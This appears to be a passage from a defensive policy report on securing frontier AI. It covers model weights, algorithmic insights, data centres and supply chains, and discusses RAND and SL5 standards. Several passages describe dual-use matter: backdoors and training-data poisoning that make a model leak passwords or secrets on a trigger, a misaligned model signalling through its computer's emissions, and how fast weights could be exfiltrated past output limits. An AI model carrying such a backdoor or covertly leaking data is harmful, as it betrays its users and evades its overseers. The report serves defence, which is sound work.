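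Developers can make distillation harder. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic also says it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. No outsider has checked these figures. The article's sources also say that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's defence partly moved the problem to another company. Distillers can also avoid the developer by buying records of other people's conversations with a model, a route that Martindale says remains hard to stop.

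### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights covers innovations in how developers design and train models, refine them after the main training, and run them efficiently. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, even though the theft would not have given them a model to run.

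Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A stolen algorithmic insight is much less useful to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so chip controls limit the damage from this kind of theft more than the damage from stolen weights. Such a thief could still sell the insight to someone better equipped.

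A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are scattered across code, documents, chat messages, laptops and people's memories. Many staff need them to do their jobs. Some of the most valuable ideas are short, so their size does little to protect them. Participants in the study said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked in a conversation at a party.

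The study lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, in the same nine categories as RAND's 2024 report on weights. Three of the new vectors are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Two more are former employees taking knowledge with them and elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly technical conversation towards secrets. The sixth is a form of data poisoning in which an attacker corrupts training data so that a model later copies sensitive information to a less secure place when it meets a trigger.

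Former employees are especially hard to guard against because they may not realise that what they know is secret. In 2025 the US Justice Department charged a Chinese national who, it alleged, had uploaded a large American technology firm's proprietary information and left to start a company. AI tools can also leak insights. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest lines from a project that its user has no permission to see.

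The experts judged that even amateurs could carry out some attacks, such as those using exposed passwords, badly configured systems or information from former employees. They worried most about spying through people. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. They marked each attack as feasible or not, and RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale, so a high score means that many experts agreed the attack was feasible.

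### Five levels of protection for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, along with the corresponding measures for protecting weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
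|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private internal models for testing; intrusion detection | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers | Sharing on a need-to-know basis; encrypted devices; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Most state operations | Isolated networks; cryptographic barriers between compartments; shielded rooms; strict travel rules | Severe |
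| ISL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Security-cleared staff; nobody in two top compartments; no remote work; on-site living quarters | Work only in approved secure locations |

The main defence is for a company to divide its secrets into compartments and give each employee access to as few as possible, so that one spy or careless remark cannot reveal everything. This conflicts with how AI researchers work, since they often need to combine ideas from several compartments.

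The study advises developers to adopt the first two levels now and considers the third achievable for an ordinary company. ISL4 and ISL5 may need government help and years of preparation, so a company that might want them later should start early on buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. The study does not specify which insights deserve protection. A company that thinks attackers are more interested in its weights than its insights could reasonably protect the weights at level 4 and the insights at level 2.

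The experts agreed on the basic measures but disagreed on expensive ones such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most of those from intelligence backgrounds considered these essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

### If rivals are only months behind, is secrecy worth it?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If such models soon match the best closed ones, stealing a closed model's weights gives the thief only a short head start, and even perfect security delays rivals only briefly. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That figure covers Chinese models rather than open-weight models, but the two groups overlap. DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its R1 model.

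Gomes (2026) takes the objection further in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unmonitored tools. Part of the evidence is a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But employees using a prohibited chatbot for convenience is weak evidence of what spies or terrorists would do if a developer guarded its weights better.

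A seven-month gap amounts to a nearly fivefold difference in effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms give a further threefold gain, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. But the gap in a dangerous skill can be smaller than the average. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, rivalled Anthropic's own Claude Mythos in hacking ability.

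The lag also depends on how much rivals can already steal or distil. Better protection would lengthen it if distillation accounts for much of the recent Chinese progress, as the US government believes. If distillation accounts for little, protecting against it would add less time, though a rival that stole a new model's weights could still eliminate its whole lag at once. Without a measurement of what distillation contributes, nobody can say how many months better security would add to the lag.

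A lead of a few months could matter more if AI systems speed up AI research. A seven-month lead now corresponds to about a twofold advantage in algorithmic efficiency. If AI made algorithms improve four times as fast, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same lead would correspond to a thirteenfold advantage. This assumes that the follower stays seven months behind. Followers with capable AI systems of their own would speed up too, and could narrow the gap. A thief who stole the leader's model could also use it to speed up their own research.

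## How could AI hardware, data centres and software be tampered with?

Stealing a copy of a model leaves the developer's systems working, but tampering with those systems can change how a model behaves or put a data centre out of action. It can also help an attacker steal secrets. Attackers can tamper with chips at the factory or during delivery, and with firmware, networks, power supplies and training data.

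Attackers have carried out some of these attacks, and researchers have demonstrated others in tests. The rest are inferences from what spies and saboteurs have done elsewhere.

| Part of the chain | What an attacker could gain | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Secrets, wrong results or an outage | Inferred |
| Emissions from working chips | Keys, design details, facts about training data | Demonstrated |
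| Server firmware | Lasting control of a machine | Demonstrated; attackers have also exploited at least one flaw |
| Delivery | Hardware to sell, or a chance to alter it | Thefts have happened; alteration is inferred |
| Links between data centres | Copied or altered traffic | Inferred |
| Power, cooling and buildings | An outage | Military strikes have happened; cheap covert sabotage is inferred |
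| Software packages | Stolen data, control of a machine | Has happened |
| Training data and downloaded models | Hidden behaviour | Demonstrated on open-weight models |

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looks for threats that defenders neglect. Drawing on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, it gives priority to problems that are specific to AI hardware, take a state's abilities to exploit, and are the shared responsibility of several suppliers. It singles out side channels, tampering with hardware before installation, and exfiltration of weights. A thief already inside could send weights out over the main network, over the separate network that administrators use to manage servers, or by a covert channel. Like RAND's scores, these priorities are expert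 judgements.

### Chips and the factories that make them

Sastry and colleagues saw the concentrated chip supply chain as an advantage for regulators. This concentration also helps a saboteur, who could reach many buyers through one supplier.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, argue that an intruder in the right network could change the firmware (built-in software) that goes onto finished chips. They work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, and interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They think Chinese agents have probably infiltrated TSMC. The public evidence they give is a set of lawsuits from 2003 and 2004, which concern theft rather than sabotage. In them, TSMC accused early employees of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC of stealing its know-how.

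A chip sabotaged to make occasional arithmetic errors would be hard to tell from a defective one. Many defective chips pass factory tests and later miscalculate without any alarm, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Operators already look for such faults. Google, for example, combines software checks, hardware screening and spare capacity. These checks would probably catch crude sabotage too, but a saboteur who knew about them could try to keep the errors below the detection threshold.

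People have built software to spoil calculations before. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes fast16, a program designed to degrade certain kinds of scientific work without attracting notice. Security researchers at SentinelLABS date it to five years before Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. They write that it "could undermine or slow scientific research programs", which describes its capability rather than any recorded damage. Guo and Tomlinson cite research showing that an attacker can make an AI model much less accurate by corrupting a graphics chip's memory.

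### Secrets that leak from working hardware

RAND's experts disagreed about side channels more than about almost anything else, and later work has not settled the disagreement. Harris and Harris watched a live demonstration in which an attacker reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from the hardware's power use alone. ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* describes another leak, GATEBLEED, which researchers at North Carolina State University found. Chips save energy by switching sections on and off, and the resulting fluctuations can reveal information about a model's training data.

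Neither demonstration recovered the weights of a large model. An encryption key would be much easier to steal because it is far smaller. For illustration, a channel that leaked 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years to carry a terabyte (eight trillion bits), while a channel that leaked only one bit per second would carry a 256-bit key in just over four minutes.

Harris and Harris nevertheless consider it plausible that some states could take weights directly from emissions under certain conditions, but they redacted their reasons. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich make the more modest claim that AI chips are probably poorly defended against side channels. The chips' secret designs also make them hard for independent researchers to study, so the small number of published attacks is weak evidence that the chips are safe.

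### Firmware and networks

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to restart the server, check its temperature or update its firmware remotely, even when the main server is off. An attacker who took over a BMC could spy on the server, interfere with its work or shut it down. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove the attacker, because firmware runs at a lower level. BMCs also connect to the management network, one of the routes by which Grunewald and Brass Gershovich fear model weights could leak.

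There is better evidence for attacks on the firmware of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) than for sabotaged chips. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's attack-research team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits for them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has also added a BMC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to Cyber Security News. The listing does not mean that an AI data centre was among the victims.

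The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 per cent of the world's BMC chips, according to Harris and Harris, and Nvidia's DGX servers all contain them. A flaw in such a widely used part could expose many data centres at once.

Attackers can also exploit shared machines. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker who gets full access to a server, for example by renting the whole physical machine, may be able to install malicious firmware that survives a factory reset and would still be there for the next customer. If the operator does not clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may also find some of the previous customer's data.

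Developers increasingly train one model across several data centres, which means sending sensitive data over long cables where an attacker could intercept or alter it. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private fibre-optic links are highly vulnerable to states, but the details are not public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable states, leaves open whether encryption can secure such links well enough.

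### Theft on the road

Thieves stole more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit between June 2026 and an NBC News investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. They break into freight companies' online accounts to find valuable loads, then pose as legitimate hauliers to collect them.

Some thefts involve force. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes a case in which a car hit the vehicle escorting $13 million of server equipment to Georgia. The escorts, who included off-duty police officers, had to stop, and the trailer continued without them and vanished. Thieves took a $10 million load bound for Texas in a similar way, apparently while sending false coordinates to its tracking app.

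WIRED reported two comparable hijackings in California but could not independently verify them, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* reports that two freight-security specialists corroborated them. The NBC and WIRED investigations are not fully independent, because both used a former detective, Gerardo Pachuca, as a source. The accounts describe rammed cars and complicit drivers, not armed robbery.

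There are better statistics on cargo theft in general, which cost $725 million in 2025 according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*. Verisk CargoNet, which tracks freight crime, counted 677 thefts in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Estimated losses rose over the same period from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, so the average loss per theft roughly tripled.

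Export controls may add to the incentive to steal AI hardware. An Nvidia DGX B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States and sells for more than $1.1 million in China. Investigators suspect that some stolen equipment goes to China, though nobody has publicly established where particular shipments ended up.

Someone who can impersonate a haulier and falsify a lorry's position could also open a server, alter it and deliver it slightly late. The reports describe no such tampering, and a thief who already has a buyer has no reason to attempt it. A spy, however, would gain more from an altered server that reached its intended owner than from a stolen one.

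### Power, cooling and buildings

In the best-documented attack on data centres, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the very largest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

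AWS divides each region into zones with separate power, cooling and networking, so that the region can survive the loss of one. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and disrupted banks, payment firms and a delivery platform. The design protects customers against a fire or power failure at one site, but not against an enemy who attacks several sites at once.

Early reports underestimated the damage. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) referred to "temporary outages". In September, AWS said it could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that some customers have permanently lost data.

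These were general cloud sites, and none of the reports describes them as training frontier models, but AI data centres also need buildings, electricity and cooling. The long outage is testing the Gulf states' multibillion-dollar AI ambitions, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). It also matters for compute governance, because a government that allows chip exports to a region is partly deciding which armies can reach the chips.

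### The $20,000 claim

Harris and Harris claim that sabotage costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. They combined two estimates from a tour of an AI data centre they took with former special forces operators in November 2024. One operator judged that a strike on a key component could be done "for under 20k [dollars]", provided the attacker had all the necessary parts. The data centre's security lead estimated that getting back online would take a year, or six months at least.

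They blacked out the method and the component, saying they had been asked not to reveal them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It rests on two people's spoken estimates, and the published text describes no test. They add that simple, cheap additions to a building would block the least expensive versions of the attack, so some operators may have fixed the weakness since.

The repair time is easier to believe than the price. The AWS sites were still offline more than six months after the drone strikes, although structural damage and a regional war make them an imperfect comparison.

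If the claim is right, a $20,000 attack could put a $2 billion facility out of use for six months to a year, without destroying all of it. If the facility has a useful life of five years, the lost use would cost $200 million to $400 million, or 10,000 to 20,000 times the price of the attack. The $20,000 is also far below the $1 million that RAND allows for a criminal syndicate's operation. But the attack may take skill, since the person who gave the low estimate had special forces training.

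The brothers also heard about two actual incidents, according to TIME. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a top US technology company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a single component of a similar facility failed, but it would have closed the facility for months if it had succeeded. The companies are unnamed, so these accounts are as hard to check as the $20,000 claim.

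### Two risks from Chinese-made parts

Data centres depend on Chinese factories for some transformers, generators and other equipment. This exposes them to tampering, in which a part arrives with a hidden means of spying or sabotage, and to having supplies withheld.

Harris and Harris write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. They also state as fact that Chinese-made transformers have contained back-door electronics. They cite a news story by CBN, a Christian broadcaster, which is weak evidence for so definite a statement. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich consider Chinese components especially risky, but caution that products made elsewhere may be susceptible too.

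A supplier can also disrupt data centres by withholding parts, which requires no hidden device. China has announced an investment in AI of one trillion yuan, or about $137 billion at market exchange rates, and Harris and Harris expect it to favour its own data centres. They predict that deliveries to American buyers will slow "mysteriously". It would be difficult to prove that the delays were deliberate, because a worldwide building boom also causes delays and many of the parts already have waiting lists of several years.

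Inspection may reveal that a transformer has been tampered with, but it doesn't help a buyer who can't get one. Stockpiling Chinese parts protects against delays, but those parts may already have been tampered with. Buying from trusted countries reduces the risk of both tampering and delays, though Harris and Harris think that moving production would take years.

The risks also reinforce each other. If a saboteur's government controls the supply of spare parts, it can prolong the outage by withholding them.

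### Software, training data and models

Attackers have already attacked AI developers through the software supply chain, as in the PyTorch case that RAND cites. Guo and Tomlinson also cite NullBulge, a criminal group that in 2024 planted malicious code on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models.

A downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways. First, the file may contain a program that runs when someone opens it. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which allows this, and attackers have exploited it. Second, even if the file is safe to open, the model's weights may contain a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. A scanner that looks for malicious code would not find the backdoor, because the weights are only numbers.

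Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes two recent demonstrations. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters (weights). When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to reveal the project's passwords or keys. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe attacked the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. In a controlled experiment, they changed about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters.

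Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a billion test prompts, each trying a different one, would cover only 0.1 per cent of them. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before they test its behaviour. A signature confirms that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, but it does not protect against a backdoor that the publisher planted or failed to notice.

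In both demonstrations, the researchers had the weights and could change them freely. An outsider who wanted to plant a backdoor in a closed frontier model would have to break into the developer's systems or poison the model's training data. Poisoning means secretly adding examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, so that the model learns the link during training. Developers are vulnerable to this because they collect much of their data from outside sources.

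Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to a hardware component that may arrive already compromised. Under their draft, new data would stay in an isolated area until it had passed automated checks and human review. They concede that reliably detecting compromised data is an unsolved research problem, and that today's best defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Human reviewers could not check all the data themselves, because reading a trillion words of training data would take more than 33,000 people a full year, at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours each.

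## What would it take to protect weights from each kind of attacker?

RAND matches its five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation, whatever products its owner uses. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so RAND also compiled a benchmark for each level, listing the measures that it and its experts judged to be the minimum. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also has all the measures from SL1 to SL3.

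| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection for weights | Examples of added staffing and testing | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Basic encryption; a log of who opens the weights | Basic training; an internal review every year | Not specified |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware keys for login | Outside penetration tests; mock phishing emails | Not specified |
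| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | A few central copies; no direct read access | Insider threat programme; elite outside testers | 2 |
| SL4 | Most state operations (OC4) | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing | Integrity tests for employees; vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | Complete network isolation; mathematically verified hardware | Supervised access for everyone; safeguards equal to those for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

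RAND says a system at any of its first four security levels can "likely thwart" the attacks in question, but only that one at the top level, SL5, "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

The first two levels consist mainly of ordinary good practice, and RAND's experts largely agreed on them. At SL1, for example, a company installs software updates on its devices within two weeks, while at SL2 it has seven days for personal devices and 21 for systems that serve customers. RAND advises companies at SL1 to buy standard security products because ones built in-house are more likely to introduce new flaws. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

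Spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. Even if a developer has excellent encryption and guards, a thief who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can bypass both.

### Using weights without being able to copy them

Passwords and firewalls do little against an employee who is entitled to use the model. For SL3, RAND therefore recommends that nobody have direct read access to the weights. Staff would instead work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three ways to build one.

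A developer can offer a few narrow functions that its security team has checked. A public service only needs to accept text and return tokens. Researchers who want to train the model further need one function that runs the model and another that sends corrections back through it. The security team has to check these functions carefully, because even a function that reveals only one weight per call would let a thief extract them all by calling it repeatedly.

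Alternatively, researchers can run any code on a server that releases very little data. RAND's example limits output to 400 kilobytes an hour, about the size of a small photograph.

The most flexible option is an isolated room. Its computers have no network connections or working USB ports, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves. Researchers can do anything with the weights there, on the assumption that they can take very little out by memorising it or writing it down. This costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

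RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access: 100 for the server with restricted output, 50 for the isolated room, and 20 for making full copies. Each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Joint approval helps because a group is less likely to contain two disloyal people than one. If each person is 98 per cent likely to be trustworthy, as Nevo assumes for illustration, a group of 20 has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one disloyal person, but only a 6 per cent chance of containing at least two. The calculation assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of the others', so these figures are too low if a foreign service sets out to recruit several people.

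The experts disagreed about how strictly to limit the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

A developer at SL3 can still serve customers over the internet, but its research slows down. Sensitive actions have to wait for a security review, and changes to sensitive code need approval from at least two people. Much popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights, so researchers would have to adapt or replace it.

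### From a benchmark to a checklist

RAND warned in 2024 that its benchmarks were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Two companies could read the SL3 benchmark differently and both claim to meet it. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* set out a standardised framework of 262 controls (specific safeguards or procedures that an auditor can check) against organised cybercrime and insider threats.

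RAND adapted the controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues, who also use it for their draft SL5 standard, describe the catalogue as the usual choice for high-security organisations. A company that already follows it can concentrate on the parts that are new.

The framework addresses 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. In the 2024 report, only 13 of the 38 vectors scored 4 or 5 for OC3 attackers, so the framework must use a lower threshold for feasibility, a revised list of vectors or new scores. Covering more than 13 vectors is sensible, since even a score of 3 means a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success per attempt.

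RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. If that is realistic, a developer could reach SL3 in about the time it takes to develop a new model. But this timeline is a design goal, not a record of how long companies have taken. A developer that starts without centralised copies of its weights or modern login systems may need longer.

### What changes when the attacker is a state

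At SL4, the defenders must assume that the attacker knows many secret software flaws and has techniques years ahead of public knowledge, so they leave so few ways into the system that their own staff can examine each one, often by hand. At the most critical points, specialised hardware has to enforce the rules, because RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware to do so. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip processes the weights, was the next strategic step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

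Another response to secret flaws is to add more independent layers of defence. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of defeating each layer. The chance of defeating all of them would be 9 per cent with two layers, 0.8 per cent with four and less than 0.01 per cent with eight. This works only if the layers are independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker finds one weakness that opens every layer, such as an administrator's master key, the total risk can't fall below 5 per cent however many layers the developer adds.

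Experts disagreed most about the measures for SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The measures that would most harm productivity and company culture were the most controversial.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It recommended storing weights on an isolated network except when they were being used to serve customers. It also called for new devices that could run a model for the public without exposing its weights.

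### A standard for developers that automate their own research

The draft SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project at the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. Its acknowledged contributors include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months for the switch.

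Developers can switch this quickly only if they have prepared in advance. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and staff vetting. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

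This forecast also shapes the design, which Thiergart and colleagues intend for a company whose AI systems are close to doing all of its AI research. Most of a model's value would then come from work inside the company, so the company would lose less by disconnecting it from the public than it would today. The case for disconnecting is much weaker for a developer that depends on selling access to its best model.

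The draft puts all protected work on a network with no outside connections, though the network can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Inside the network, one or more weight enclaves hold the systems with direct access to protected weights, including those for training, inference and studying the model's inner workings. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed.

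Requiring signed code makes theft harder but slows the work, because programmers cannot type commands and try things out inside an enclave the way AI researchers routinely do. To reduce the slowdown, the draft allows faster experimentation on the wider isolated network, where AI systems can write and run experiments in confined environments without accessing the protected weights.

The buildings follow part of the US rules for facilities that handle secret intelligence. Each sensitive area has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, double doors that admit a few people at a time, and no wireless devices. Racks in a weight enclave need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding guards against eavesdroppers and against an AI model that might learn to send messages by varying its computer's emissions. The draft treats such a model as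 a kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend).

Employees fall into five sensitivity levels, and vetting, monitoring and contractual duties increase with each. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and with referees. Only people at the highest level may enter a sensitive area without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present. The company rescreens staff at the highest level every 13 months and those at the lowest level every 18 months.

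### How quickly could the weights leave?

A thief inside a weight enclave still has to get the weights out. The draft therefore puts a physical limit on how much data can leave each second. Unlike an alarm, the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

The draft sets no figure, so consider an illustrative model whose weights take up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. The minimum time to copy them is

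time = size in bits ÷ bits per second.

An attacker could copy the weights out in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many home connections offer, but would need 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

But the same connection has to carry the model's legitimate answers. A public service that sends one million tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second, which is enough for an attacker to send out all the weights in about six days. Each token in a vocabulary of 200,000 can be encoded in 18 bits instead of 32, but that would lower the requirement only to 18 megabits per second and lengthen the theft to about ten days.

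A thief may not need all 2 TB. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits. Many models also consist partly of separate "experts", so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide a dangerous capability. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 TB | Time to copy 200 GB |
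|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 570 years | 57 years |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection. In practice, stolen data would have to share it with real answers, and the operator would notice if those answers suddenly stopped. A thief who could hide in only 1 per cent of a 32-megabit connection would need about 19 months for the full weights, or 58 days for 200 gigabytes (GB). Monitoring is therefore still valuable because it forces the thief to go slowly.

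RAND suggests limiting total output from researchers' unrestricted code to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. If that limit applied to all outgoing traffic from the 2 TB model, it would allow about 5 kilobits per second, or roughly 160 tokens per second at 4 bytes each. That might be enough for a small research team, but the public service in the example sends more than 6,000 times as much. This helps to explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that needn't restrict legitimate work much, while others said they were ineffective and very harmful to such work.

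The total limit has to apply across all accounts, because individual quotas that look strict can add up to a lot of data. RAND gives the example of a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. A single researcher would need almost 17 years to take 200 GB, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need four months. If everyone used their full quota, 600 GB would leave each year, which is 30 per cent of the model and far above the suggested 1 per cent.

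Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping more of the work inside the enclave. The system could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into a summary. If nine-tenths of the tokens in the example were reasoning, removing them would cut the required speed to 3.2 megabits per second and raise the minimum time needed to steal the weights to 58 days.

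The method works only while models are much larger than the outputs people need from them. An attacker could steal a small model with dangerous abilities under almost any practical limit. An output limit also does little against distillation. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers would take less than nine hours at one million tokens a second, assuming 2,000 output tokens each.

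### Training across several sites

The draft SL5 standard makes it much harder to train one model across several data centres, which developers do when a single site doesn't have enough chips or electricity. It prohibits direct network connections between weight enclaves in different buildings, and it requires any transfer above the limit on outgoing data to be made on encrypted storage devices.

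A courier who delivers 2 TB once a day carries an average of 185 megabits per second, far more than a strict output limit would allow. The problem is delay, because data centres that train a model together normally exchange updates over a network many times a day. If they did so every ten seconds, to take an illustrative figure, a daily courier would replace 8,640 exchanges with one.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might tolerate daily exchanges, because separate sites could gather experience between exchanges. They call this speculative and say distributed training may be infeasible under their rules. A developer could avoid the problem by building one very large site, but it would then have to find enough power in one place, and a single attack could stop all of its work.

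They might relax the rule if somebody showed that long-distance links could withstand a state attacker. The draft already requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. It does not yet settle how to keep work going when one of the devices fails and, as a secure device should, blocks all traffic.

A rule that discourages distributed training could help inspectors, because governments find it easier to monitor a few large sites than many small ones. It could also put smaller developers at a disadvantage if they rely on spare capacity in several places.

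### A data centre that only runs finished models

A facility is easier to secure if it does fewer things. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that run trained models and meet SL5. The design protects the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send.

It divides the facility into strictly separate parts, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes connect some of the parts. Their hardware lets data travel in only one direction, for example because one end has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver. An attacker cannot send commands back through such a link, however many software flaws they know.

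Running a model still requires prompts to go in and answers to come out. A diode on the outgoing path would not stop weights disguised as an answer, so the operator also has to control what the sending side can transmit. RAND proposes formally verified protocols for communication between the separate parts. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every case, whereas ordinary tests check only some cases. Such proofs are impractical for very complex systems, which is one reason the design includes as few features as possible.

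A proof's specification may omit something that matters, such as radio emissions, and a factory may build a chip that differs from the verified design. The operator therefore still needs shielding, guards and trusted suppliers.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a consultant, describe a similar exercise in designing an AI data centre to withstand attacks by a state. They began by listing the losses the facility had to prevent, then removed every process and feature it could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and restrictions on what anyone may bring in. It provides intermittent service to users who can wait for answers.

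One design exercise concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If this is right, developers cannot reach the highest security level by adding guards and security software to their existing sites. The exercise did not compare finished buildings, though.

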